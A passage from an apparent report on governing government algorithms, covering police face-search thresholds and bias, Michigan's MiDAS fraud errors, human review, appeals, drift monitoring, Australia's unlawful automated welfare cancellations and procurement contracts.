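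To set a new threshold, the agency decides how many false matches it will accept, such as 5 in every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database. It runs real probe images against the full database with each known person's photographs hidden, and finds the score that only 5 in 1,000 of these searches exceed. It then measures how many correct matches still score above that threshold.

Choosing a threshold that returns as many possible matches as before, as police may be tempted to do, would defeat the purpose of replacing the algorithm. If most of the old matches were wrong, as in case A, a more accurate algorithm could reach the old total only by returning wrong faces too.

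The agency can then run the new algorithm alongside the old one, giving both the same probe images but showing officers only the old results. Where the two disagree, trained examiners judge whether either is right, without knowing which algorithm returned which face. The new algorithm will sometimes find a likely suspect in a serious crime whom the old one missed, so the agency needs a rule for such results before it starts. It could pass them on only after a second examiner agrees, or avoid the problem by using closed cases.

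A comparison by ethnic group and sex takes longer than an overall comparison. To reliably distinguish a false positive rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, analysts need about 2,300 independent searches for each group. If 1 per cent of the 25,000 monthly searches are for Black women, matching their share of arrests, it would take more than nine months to collect them. Analysts can speed this up by adding old searches, but a trial of a few weeks would be too short to show that the new algorithm is fair to Black women.

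Finally, the agency should be able to return to the old algorithm if the new one fails. It should keep the old software and templates for some months after the switch, and continue making old-style templates for new photographs. Otherwise, the old algorithm couldn't search photographs added since the switch. The agency should also record which algorithm and threshold produced each result, so that investigators can find the affected cases if the new algorithm turns out to have a fault.

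### A perfect score from Idemia

The replacement algorithm comes from the French company Idemia. The Home Office chose it in an open competition that included tests of the bidders' algorithms, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches as the Cognitec test.

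The algorithm made no mistakes at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, so its error rates could not differ between groups in that range. The highest score it gave to a wrong face in a non-mated search was 3,051, and the lowest score it gave to the right person was 3,981.

This is an excellent result, but a test with no errors can't show how the algorithm behaves when it makes them. A fairer comparison uses a lower threshold for Idemia's algorithm, where its overall false positive rate is close to Cognitec's at 0.8. The figures are again per 1,000 searches.

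| | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person found | 990 | 1,000 |
| Wrong face returned, all | 27 | 20 |
| White | 0.4 | 15 |
| Asian | 40 | 24 |
| Black | 55 | 24 |
| Black women | 99 | 38 |

The Idemia algorithm's errors are spread much more evenly across groups, and the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between them at this threshold. Black women still had the highest error rate. The volunteers included 60 Black women, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

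The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may also shrink or close in the real database. With 19 million photographs to compare, the closest lookalike will probably score higher than 3,051, and with a blurred probe image, the right person may score lower than 3,981. If the gap closes, police will have to trade off false matches against missed ones. The test found no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be nearly 1 in 1,000, even on similar images.

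The Home Office says it will base the recommended threshold on this test and other evidence, and will monitor the results. But it also says the police can consider changing the threshold as "a matter of operational policy". If forces again complained about too few leads, they could ask for a lower threshold. At a threshold of 2,010, the new algorithm returned a wrong face in 9 per cent of non-mated searches for Black women. A published upper limit on false matches for each group would make lowering the threshold harder to justify and easier for outsiders to notice.

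### Where the replacement stood in late 2026

In December 2025 the Home Office expected police to start testing the new algorithm in live use in early 2026. On 25 March 2026 Jones told Parliament that the testing would start "in the coming months", and that an evaluation would inform any decision to introduce the algorithm nationally. The government had committed £26 million to the new system. An earlier budget had set aside £3.9 million for a national face-matching service, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

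The police inspectorate still found bias in the algorithm in its November 2026 report, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This suggests that forces had not yet moved to the replacement when inspectors examined their work. By then, more than two years had passed since police chiefs restored the lower threshold. At 25,000 searches a month, forces would have run over 600,000 searches in that time.

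Some delay is reasonable, because a hurried switch could lose photographs or introduce new errors, but it doesn't justify leaving the old threshold unchanged in the meantime. On the laboratory's images, raising the Cognitec threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would lose 16 correct matches per 1,000 mated searches and prevent 25 of the 27 false matches per 1,000 non-mated searches. Police could test that setting on old cases in weeks, without new software or templates. They may have done so, but the public can't tell because the threshold is secret.

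### The American attempt to replace everything

The US Department of Homeland Security has tried a larger replacement. Its biometric database, IDENT, dates from 1994 and holds fingerprints, faces and iris scans of hundreds of millions of people. In 2016 the department began a programme called HART (Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology) to replace the whole system, including its storage and matching software.

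The department expected to finish HART by 2021. In June 2021, GAO found that no part of it was in use. The estimated cost was then $4.3 billion, and the department planned to replace IDENT's existing functions that December. It missed that date too, and was still relying on IDENT when GAO reviewed the programme again in September 2023.

The British project is much narrower, since it provides a new face-matching service and keeps the rest of the Police National Database. Its known delays are also shorter. An agency that waits for a new platform before adopting a better algorithm risks keeping the old algorithm's errors until it has moved every fingerprint record. If engineers can replace the face matcher separately in the old system, they can correct those errors years earlier.

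## Adding human review and a right of appeal

Human review is often the first safeguard an agency adds, because the old system can stay almost unchanged. It keeps producing flags, and an employee has to agree with a flag before anyone loses money or becomes a suspect. But the employee may see only the data the system used and so repeat its mistake. If both are wrong, the person affected needs a way to appeal.

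### How MiDAS decided fraud without staff

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS. The agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. State auditors had also found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A state report described MiDAS as designed to run without human intervention (FOX 17, 2016, *State audit shows UIA computer failures*).

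MiDAS ran that way for almost two years, on cases dating back as far as 2007, Government Technology reported. It decided whether people had been overpaid and whether they had committed fraud. In many cases it spread an employer's quarterly wage total evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt averaged yearly income, so people appeared to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The published reasons for its errors suggest that MiDAS used fixed rules rather than a learned model.

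Gilman (2026) adds in *Code and Consequences* that MiDAS did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, and that its notices were designed to make people inadvertently admit to fraud. The penalty was 400 per cent, so a supposed overpayment of $2,000 could become a demand for $10,000 before interest. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy.

### What the reviews found

The 93 per cent error rate usually quoted for MiDAS comes from a state review of only some of the 53,633 fraud cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed all the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

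| Who handled the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

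When an investigator had handled a finding, the agency reversed it about half as often as when the computer had acted alone. The cases referred to investigators may have been different from the start, so this is not a fair test of human review. Halfway through its review of the investigators' cases, the agency reported that 72 per cent of the reversals involved averaged wages (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). An investigator who relied on the average would have made the same mistake as the computer, and she needed the employer's weekly figures to catch it.

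In August 2015 the agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically and had trained staff make them instead. In the year to September 2016, judges still reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41 per cent of cases. That figure covers every kind of case, and people often brought new facts to their hearings, so it does not measure how often staff were wrong about fraud. But it suggests the agency was still making many decisions without important facts.

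### Nine years to a settlement

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested on its website before the deadline, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency reviewed the information he had submitted, found that he had been eligible, and returned the money.

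Bauserman and two other claimants sued. The agency argued that they had sued too late and could have used the ordinary remedies in unemployment law. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit began when the state first took a person's property. Under that rule, Bauserman and Teddy Broe had filed their claims in time, but Karl Williams had not.

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test and denied damages in this case.

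In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of about $6,700 each before any legal fees. MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people. The state agreed to sweeping reforms of the system in 2017 and later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace it, according to Bridge Michigan.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence that doesn't share the system's error. If the system averaged wages over a quarter, a payslip for the disputed week would be enough, but a second copy of the quarterly total would not.

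The reviewer also needs to know why the system flagged the case. The Dutch employees who checked childcare claims were not told this. But seeing a score of 0.91 could sway her before she has looked at any evidence. One compromise is to show the reason without the score, for example "employer reports wages for weeks claimed".

If a proper check takes 45 minutes, including a call to the employer, an employee with six hours a day for casework can complete eight. Four employees can check 32 flags a day. If the system sends them 300 a day, they have less than five minutes for each. The agency has to hire more staff or raise the threshold until the system flags no more cases than its staff can check.

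Michigan's agency later faced this problem with the 2.1 million fraud investigations it recorded between January 2020 and December 2022. It closed 73 per cent of them in that time, but partly through rules built into MiDAS, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential.

Disagreeing with the system should take no more effort than agreeing with it. If an employee can uphold a flag with one click but needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature to clear it, she will uphold doubtful flags when she is busy. The agency should also tell her what happened to her past decisions, especially those a judge overturned, because otherwise she may repeat the same mistake for years.

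### Measuring whether review is real

The override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, is the easiest measure to collect. To interpret it, the agency has to know how many flags are wrong. It can estimate this by having experienced staff thoroughly recheck a random sample of flags.

Suppose the recheck shows that 40 per cent of flags are wrong, and three reviewers each receive 1,000 flags. The first rejects 1 per cent of them, all correctly. The second rejects 40 per cent at random, and the third examines the evidence.

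| | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Third reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 10 | 400 | 350 |
| Wrong flags caught, out of 400 | 10 | 160 | 320 |
| Correct flags rejected by mistake, out of 600 | 0 | 240 | 30 |
| Share of upheld flags that are wrong | 39% | 40% | 12% |

The first reviewer leaves 390 of the 400 errors in place, so her review adds almost nothing. The second reviewer's override rate equals the error rate, yet the flags he upholds are no more reliable than the ones he received. A very low override rate is therefore a warning, but a higher one doesn't prove that review works.

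The time spent per case can help identify reviewers who aren't checking anything. If the procedure requires a phone call, a reviewer with a median of 90 seconds per case is probably often skipping it. But a reviewer can spend a long time on a case without looking at the right evidence, and some flags are obviously wrong within a minute.

Planted test cases measure a reviewer's accuracy directly. A supervisor adds invented cases with known answers to the queue and removes them before any letter goes out. The test cases have to include correct flags as well as wrong ones, or a reviewer who cleared everybody would get a perfect score. Small tests can be misleading, because a reviewer who catches all 20 wrong flags in a test could still be missing as many as 14 per cent of wrong flags in general.

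### What inspectors found in police face searches

British police already had rules for human review of face searches. The policing minister, Jones, told Parliament that a trained user and the investigating officer had to assess every match. When the Home Office published laboratory results showing racial bias in the search, it wrote that police were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" (*Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*).

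HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, published its inspection of these searches in November 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes the report from coverage in the Guardian. Some investigators did not know that results were "intelligence rather than evidence", meaning that police had to make further enquiries before acting against anyone. Some did not do enough to corroborate a match, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

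The inspectors also found that some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. The data protection regulator audited police forces and found gaps in training, senior oversight and record-keeping, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

Police ran 291,341 facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports these figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the inspectorate. Assessing the results of those roughly 215,600 searches would take about 36,000 hours a year, even at only ten minutes each.

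Comparing the two photographs is also a weak check on its own. The software picks out people who look alike, so the same resemblance may fool an officer. A phone record or a witness who places the suspect in another town is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the face.

### Does human oversight excuse faulty tools?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely too readily on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it. He argues that people are often unable to do the job these policies give them, so the policies make faulty tools seem safe enough to use and shift responsibility from the officials who chose the tool to the employee who approved its output. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form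 of oversight works before submitting the plan for democratic review.

The British face search supports his argument. Officials offered human checks as protection against a known bias, but inspectors later found that some investigators skipped the checks or did not understand why they were needed. The US personnel office's advice on hiring tools raises the same concern, because if an official's independent review takes a tool out of the high-impact category, the promise of review also removes the duty to test the tool.

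However, people can sometimes catch a model's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania whose risk tool had displayed some incorrect scores. It found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the families, so they did not have to rely on the score.

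In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched group stereotypes. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find that pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

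These results are encouraging, but answering questions about an invented case is easier than working through a queue with five minutes for each claim. They are good evidence that human review doesn't always fail, but they don't show that a particular agency's review works. Green therefore seems right to demand evidence, and an agency that can't show its reviewers catch errors should not count them as a safeguard.

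### Notices people can answer

People can't use a right of appeal if they don't know about the decision or the reason for it. Broe faced a demand for more than $8,000 and said the agency's earlier messages had not reached him. State auditors concluded the agency needed to explain better why it accused people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Judges at the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) were still divided over the case of Lillian Scott, who wanted to appeal late because the notices in her two cases had not told her enough.

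A notice should say that an automated system selected the case and give a factual reason that the person can dispute. "Our system identified possible misrepresentation" is too vague to dispute. A useful notice might read: "Your employer reported $6,500 for July to September. We assumed that you earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. Which weeks did you work?" If a learned model selected the case, the notice should state the discrepancy that the caseworker found. If the caseworker found nothing beyond a high score, the agency has no good reason to stop the payment.

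The notice should also make clear that the agency has to prove its case. When Michigan reviewed its findings, it reversed those based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which the state often had difficulty getting. If a state agency struggles to obtain those records, it can hardly expect an unemployed person to produce them within a few weeks.

Police suspects may find it even harder to learn what happened. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their use of face search, so someone could wrongly become a suspect without knowing why. Forces should log every search and tell people when a face match led to their arrest.

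### Paying people during the dispute

Bauserman appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund six months later. Pausing collection as soon as someone appeals would prevent this. If someone is still receiving benefits, the agency can keep paying them until an independent person has heard the case. In 1970 the US Supreme Court recognised a right to a hearing before the government cuts off welfare benefits.

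Continuing payments until a dispute is decided has a cost. Suppose 100 people each dispute the loss of $300 a week, wait ten weeks for a decision, and 60 turn out to be entitled. Paying everyone during the wait would give $120,000 to people who weren't entitled, some of which the agency could recover. Paying nobody would withhold $180,000 from people who were entitled, and back pay comes too late for someone who has been evicted. Halving the wait would halve both amounts.

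The main exception is identity theft, because money sent to a criminal using a stolen name is unlikely to be recovered. Gilman cites an official estimate that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion from US unemployment insurance during the pandemic, much of it through organised crime. Agencies can reasonably hold a payment while they confirm the claimant's identity, but that check needs a short deadline. In December 2022 Michigan had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments related to nearly 80 per cent of them.

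### Sending appeal results back

Gilman argues that individual hearings can't repair the systemic harm an automated system causes. A judge may correct the wage figures for one person while the system goes on averaging everyone else's. To make appeals more useful, the agency has to record why appeals succeed and send those reasons to whoever can change the system.

Michigan's list of reasons shows how much an agency can learn from recording why decisions are reversed. Besides the 72 per cent of reversals that involved averaged wages, 15 per cent followed new information that staff obtained by contacting the claimant. In 7.5 per cent, the agency already had information on file that had arrived after the original decision. In another 5 per cent, or about 340 cases, there had been no overpayment and so no fraud, and a simple automatic check could have blocked those findings. The agency compiled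 this list in 2017. If it had recorded the same reasons for successful appeals in 2014, averaging would probably have stood out within months.

An agency could require a wider check after, say, three successful appeals on the same ground. Until the check was finished, the agency would suspend action in every open case that depended on the disputed rule or input. Analysts should be more careful about using appeal results to retrain a model, because they know the outcomes only for people who appealed, which is another form of the selective labels problem.

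### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period. Another 62,784 findings went unappealed, so only about 7 per cent of the total were resolved on appeal. The agency later reversed about 44,100 of the unappealed findings, nearly nine for every case resolved on appeal. An official could have misread the low number of appeals as a sign that most people accepted the findings.

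Many people never had a fair chance to appeal. In 2014 the agency did not properly notify people it accused, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Others may have been unable to afford help or may have feared making things worse.

The success rate of appeals is also an unreliable measure of the error rate. Open Minds reports that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, implying a 92 per cent error rate, compared with 70 per cent among findings that nobody appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. An agency can get a better estimate by rechecking a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged. If Michigan had rechecked just 50 of them in early 2014, it would probably have found about 35 that needed reversing.

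## Monitoring a model and controlling changes to it

A model that passes every test can still drift, because other offices change the records it uses and parliaments amend the laws it helps to apply. An agency therefore has to keep measuring a model after approving it, and control changes to everything the model depends on.

### How a sound model goes wrong

Sometimes the claimants change. For example, a model might be trained on cases from good economic times, when a sudden fall in declared earnings was rare and often false. In a recession, thousands of people would honestly report such a fall, and the model would flag them.

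A change in benefit rules can do the same damage. If parliament lets claimants keep more savings, a balance that used to mean an overpayment becomes legal, but the model still adds points for it.

Another office may also redefine a field. Suppose housing staff start entering 0 for "rent not yet confirmed", when 0 used to mean "pays no rent". The overnight run produces no error message, and the model scores new tenants as if they paid no rent.

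Sculley and colleagues, engineers at Google, gave an early account of these problems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A model combines its inputs, so a change to one can alter how much all the others matter. They also warned that other programs may use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. In one example, a company changes its product numbers but keeps the old ones for a while, and a model keeps using them. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model breaks. The paper draws on experience rather than measurement, but the same failure could easily happen in a benefits system with decades of leftover fields.

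A model can also go wrong when it is retrained on results from cases it selected. Suppose East and West each have 1,000 claims, and 50 are wrong in each. The model rates East as slightly riskier, so caseworkers check 120 claims there and 80 in West, finding six errors in East and four in West. If analysts treat every unchecked claim as correct, East now looks 50 per cent riskier. The retrained model sends all 200 checks to East, where caseworkers find ten errors, and West appears to have none. This is the selective labels problem, and it recurs with each retraining. Regular random checks in both areas would show that the error rates are equal.

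Such changes are hard to notice in newer systems too. Ferreira and Rocha (2025), in *From Pre-labeling to Production*, studied Brasil Participativo, a government platform where Brazilians propose policies and a model sorts the proposals by topic. The model's developers got their data as a file, updated it once, in April 2025, and did not update it again. Between March and October, citizens submitted 8,647 new proposals. One team member said requests for data or tools usually took two to three months.

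The developers had also used a language model to label the proposals. About six months later, three experts labelled a sample of 200 by hand. In the 159 cases where at least two experts agreed, their label differed from the language model's about half the time. If a team monitors a model against labels like these, the model may score well by repeating the language model's mistakes. Ferreira and Rocha warn that drift could have gone unnoticed, but they did not measure whether any had occurred.

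### Watching the scores

The quickest check compares this month's scores with those from when the agency approved the model. Analysts often use the population stability index. They divide the original scores into bands, then calculate this for each band and add up the results:

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the analysts chose four bands that each held a quarter of the original claims.

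| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 × ln 1.6 = 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 × ln 0.6 = 0.051 |
| Total | | | 0.133 |

By a common rule of thumb in credit scoring, an index below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. With an index of 0.13, the agency should look for a cause but doesn't need to stop the model.

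Analysts can calculate the index every night because it doesn't require outcomes, but it can miss important changes. If the actual shares were reversed, with 40 per cent of claims in the highest band, the index would be the same, although caseworkers might face far more flags. The index also changes little when a small group grows or shrinks. If the share of claims passing the threshold rose from 1 to 2 per cent, the agency would be flagging twice as many people, but an index comparing flagged with unflagged claims would be only 0.007. Analysts should therefore track the number of flags as well.

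The index also can't show that the meaning of a score has changed. After the savings reform, claimants might hold the same balances as before and get the same scores. The index would then be zero, even though many of the flags would be wrong.

### Checking a random sample

To find out whether decisions are still right, somebody has to check some. If about 3 per cent of decisions are wrong, and the agency wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, the sample it needs is:

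1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,120 cases

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95 per cent of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The agency has to draw the cases at random from all decisions, including claims the model did not flag.

A sample of this size gives a good estimate of the overall rate but is too small for almost any other purpose. If a group makes up 5 per cent of claimants, the sample contains about 56 of them, and the margin of error for that group is about 4.5 points either way. Comparing two years is also difficult. If the estimate rises from 3 to 4 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

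The checkers also need a correct standard to check against. Services Australia's sample reviews missed a pension error for years, partly because staff trusted the system's calculations. In a later failure involving the same agency, the standard was out of date.

### How "must" became "may" in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or don't apply for enough jobs. Since 2018 it has run on a large automated system that uses fixed rules rather than a learned model. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the system and is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia makes the payments.

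People collect demerit points for missed obligations. After five points and two reviews of whether they can meet those obligations, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, a first failure costs them a week's payment and a second costs two weeks' payment. After a third, their payment is cancelled, and they have to wait four weeks and reapply.

Until April 2022, the law required the government to impose the penalty if someone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

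The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the effects of leaving a welfare payment system's code unchanged. When a Services Australia employee recorded that someone had no reasonable excuse for a third failure, the system cancelled the payment immediately, without giving anyone a chance to decide against it. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* reports that 964 people had their payments cancelled this way before the department stopped it.

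The department saw the amendment as a way to make the law fit existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood no impacts on Services Australia had been identified. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

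Testing did not catch the error either, because DEWR tested new software against its own business rules, which nobody had updated to match the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, while advising on something else. The department received draft advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July.

### Code that nobody could safely repair

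DEWR then hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. Programmers had often bypassed the part of the software meant to hold the rules and written quick fixes straight into the code. This left thousands of duplicated, conflicting or needlessly complex lines, and no document linked the code to the law. The system also had no dedicated maintenance budget, though Deloitte did not think money explained all of the decay.

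Repairs could cause new harm. Two defects dating from 2018 had wrongly penalised 1,165 people. While fixing them, the department's technicians introduced another defect, which led to incorrect penalties for 73 more. Another problem, found in May 2024, affected 88 people.

Deloitte compared these 1,326 people with the more than 640,000 cases the system processes each month, and calculated a detected error rate below 0.01 per cent over five years. That rate understates the problem because it counts the same job seeker again every month and leaves out the 964 unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman found that every cancellation the system made under the amended section in those 27 months was unlawful, so the error rate for that kind of decision was 100 per cent.

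Ordinary sampling would probably have missed these cancellations as well. The system made about 36 a month, so a random sample of 1,120 from 640,000 cases would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including even one. An agency should sample each type of serious decision separately. In this case, staff could have read every cancellation file.

Deloitte's evidence is limited because the firm had no access to live data. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025), the review also did not cover Services Australia's systems or decisions made by people. Deloitte had to correct faulty citations in its statement, and it apologised to the department over the longer report that accompanied it (Deloitte, 2025). But the Ombudsman investigated separately and also found that the system did not follow the law.

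### Controlling a change

Change control means nobody alters a live system without a record, a test and an approval. For a model, the record has to cover the model file, the threshold, the training data and the program that prepares the inputs, because a change to any of them can change who gets flagged. The system should store the version number with every score so that the agency can find every score that a faulty version produced.

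Someone who knows the law, someone who knows the policy and someone who knows the code should each sign off on a change separately. In Australia, each team relied on knowledge it assumed the other had. The agency also needs to start this process when a law changes, even if no programmer has asked to change anything. A document linking each section of the law to the code that applies it would let officials look up which programs a change in its wording affects.

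The tests should be based on the law rather than on the old business rules. A test for the 2022 amendment could use an invented job seeker who missed a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse but came in that afternoon. To pass, the system must wait for an official's decision. The old code would have cancelled the payment and failed the test.

As with a new face-matching algorithm, the agency can run a new model alongside the old one before relying on it. Suppose each flags 1,000 claims, and 800 are on both lists. Staff need to check only the 200 claims that the old model alone flagged and the 200 that the new one alone flagged. If they find 30 errors in the old model's 200 and 60 in the new model's, the new one catches 30 more errors for the same number of checks. Neither list includes the errors that both models miss, so the agency still needs its random sample.

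A shadow run has to use the whole system. The Brazilian developers built a two-part model that looked best when they tested the parts separately. In simulated live use, it was 53 per cent accurate, against 66 per cent for a simpler version, because the first part was overconfident and handled proposals it should have passed to the second.

The agency also needs a fallback. Deloitte advised keeping copies of the last working version so that the department could return to it at once. This works after a bad software release, but not after a change in the law, when the previous version may be unlawful. In that case the fallback has to be a manual process or random selection, and staff should practise it in advance.

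Finally, officials should decide in advance which results will lead them to stop the model. The limits below are examples, and the right numbers depend on how much harm a wrong flag does.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| An important input is missing for over 2% of claims | The system holds that night's flags automatically |
| The number of flags doubles in a week | Staff hold new flags until they find the cause |
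| The stability index passes 0.1 | Analysts report on the cause within a month |
| Flagged claims are wrong no more often than randomly chosen ones | The owner stops the model |
| A law the model depends on changes | The model stops on the day the law takes effect unless all three approvers have signed |

When an agency decides to stop an automated action, it must also stop the software from carrying it out. In September 2024, DEWR paused a second type of cancellation, for people who had not re-engaged with employment services within four weeks. Because of errors in the department's internal processes, the system still cancelled another 45 people's payments. Deloitte recommended that whenever the department pauses its power to cancel payments, it should also block the messages that trigger those cancellations in Services Australia's computers.

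### Restarting the framework

The repairs have taken more than two years. In December 2025 the government funded human decision-makers for penalties that reduce or cancel payments, and DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) to remove automation where the law requires a person to decide. Duggan, the department's head, says in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the department and Services Australia have also written a joint protocol on who does what when a law changes.

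On 26 October 2026 the department restarted its powers to cancel payments when people do not re-engage within four weeks and to suspend payments when people refuse work. DEWR expects to restart the rest in early 2027, including the cancellations at the centre of the Ombudsman's report.

Restarting in stages is sensible, but the department did not begin with a small power. In a joint statement with four other groups, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says officials cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the restarted rules in the year before the pause. If that is right, errors in a small share of these decisions could affect more people than the 964.

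The groups also object that the department has not adequately shown how it will prevent unlawful decisions. In 2022 Parliament required a set of safeguards for digital employment services, the Digital Protections Framework, but it was still a draft when the penalties resumed. The department could answer part of the objection by publishing its test results and the error rate that would trigger another pause.

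### What to put in the contract

An agency that buys a model can monitor it only if the supplier cooperates. Since suppliers often give vague answers when answering is voluntary, the agency should write its rights into the contract.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, made some of these rights compulsory for US federal agencies, but it treats them unequally.

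| Subject | What M-25-22 asks for |
|---|---|
| Data and models | Required: terms on who owns what, and no training of commercial AI on non-public agency data without consent |
| Test access | Required: enough access and time for the agency's own tests, using data the agency has defined. Recommended: keeping that data from the supplier |
| Exit | Required: protection against dependence on one supplier, such as portable data and models |
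| Return to an earlier version | Encouraged, if a new version performs badly |
| Notice of updates | Agencies should consider asking for notice before the supplier adds AI features |

Agencies should follow the advice to hide their test data, because a supplier that knows the test cases can tune its model to pass them. The provision on updates is much too weak for an embedded model. If the agency tests the model every quarter and the supplier replaces it the day after a test, the agency will spend three months relying on results from a model it no longer runs. A better contract would give the agency 60 days' notice of any change to the model, a copy of the new version to test, and the right to keep the old version until the new one passes.

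M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them. A contract with yearly options therefore comes under the rules fairly soon, but one with four years left to run may not until those years are over. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memorandum on large language models, also adds new terms when a contract is extended. Renewal is a good time to ask for new terms because the supplier wants the extension. These contract rules do not cover models that an agency built itself.

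### Is monitoring worth the money?

The British model that scores benefit advances saved less than £5 million in three years, or less than £1.7 million a year. If the department checked 1,120 random cases a year at eight a day, the work would take 140 working days and cost £42,000 at £300 a day. Two analysts at £80,000 each would bring the total to about £200,000 a year, or about 12 per cent of the annual savings.

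That seems a reasonable price, but if a model saves £150,000 a year, the same monitoring would cost more than the model saves. The agency could share analysts between several models or use a simpler selection rule that needs less attention. If neither is practical, it should retire the model. Skipping the monitoring would make the savings look larger, but the agency couldn't know whether they were still real.

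M-25-22 tells agencies to review periodically, where practicable, whether an AI system is worth its running costs and risks, and to set criteria for retiring it. The costs in such a review should include the staff time spent on false positives and any money the agency later has to return.

The Australian department had to repay more than A$1.2 million after the three programming errors, according to InnovationAus' *Senate demands release of welfare tech probe*. Job seekers should have received that money anyway, so it is a poor measure of what the failure cost. The larger expense was probably the outside reviews, the new decision-makers and more than two years of repairs to a system that had no maintenance budget.

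## Switching a model off and repairing its decisions

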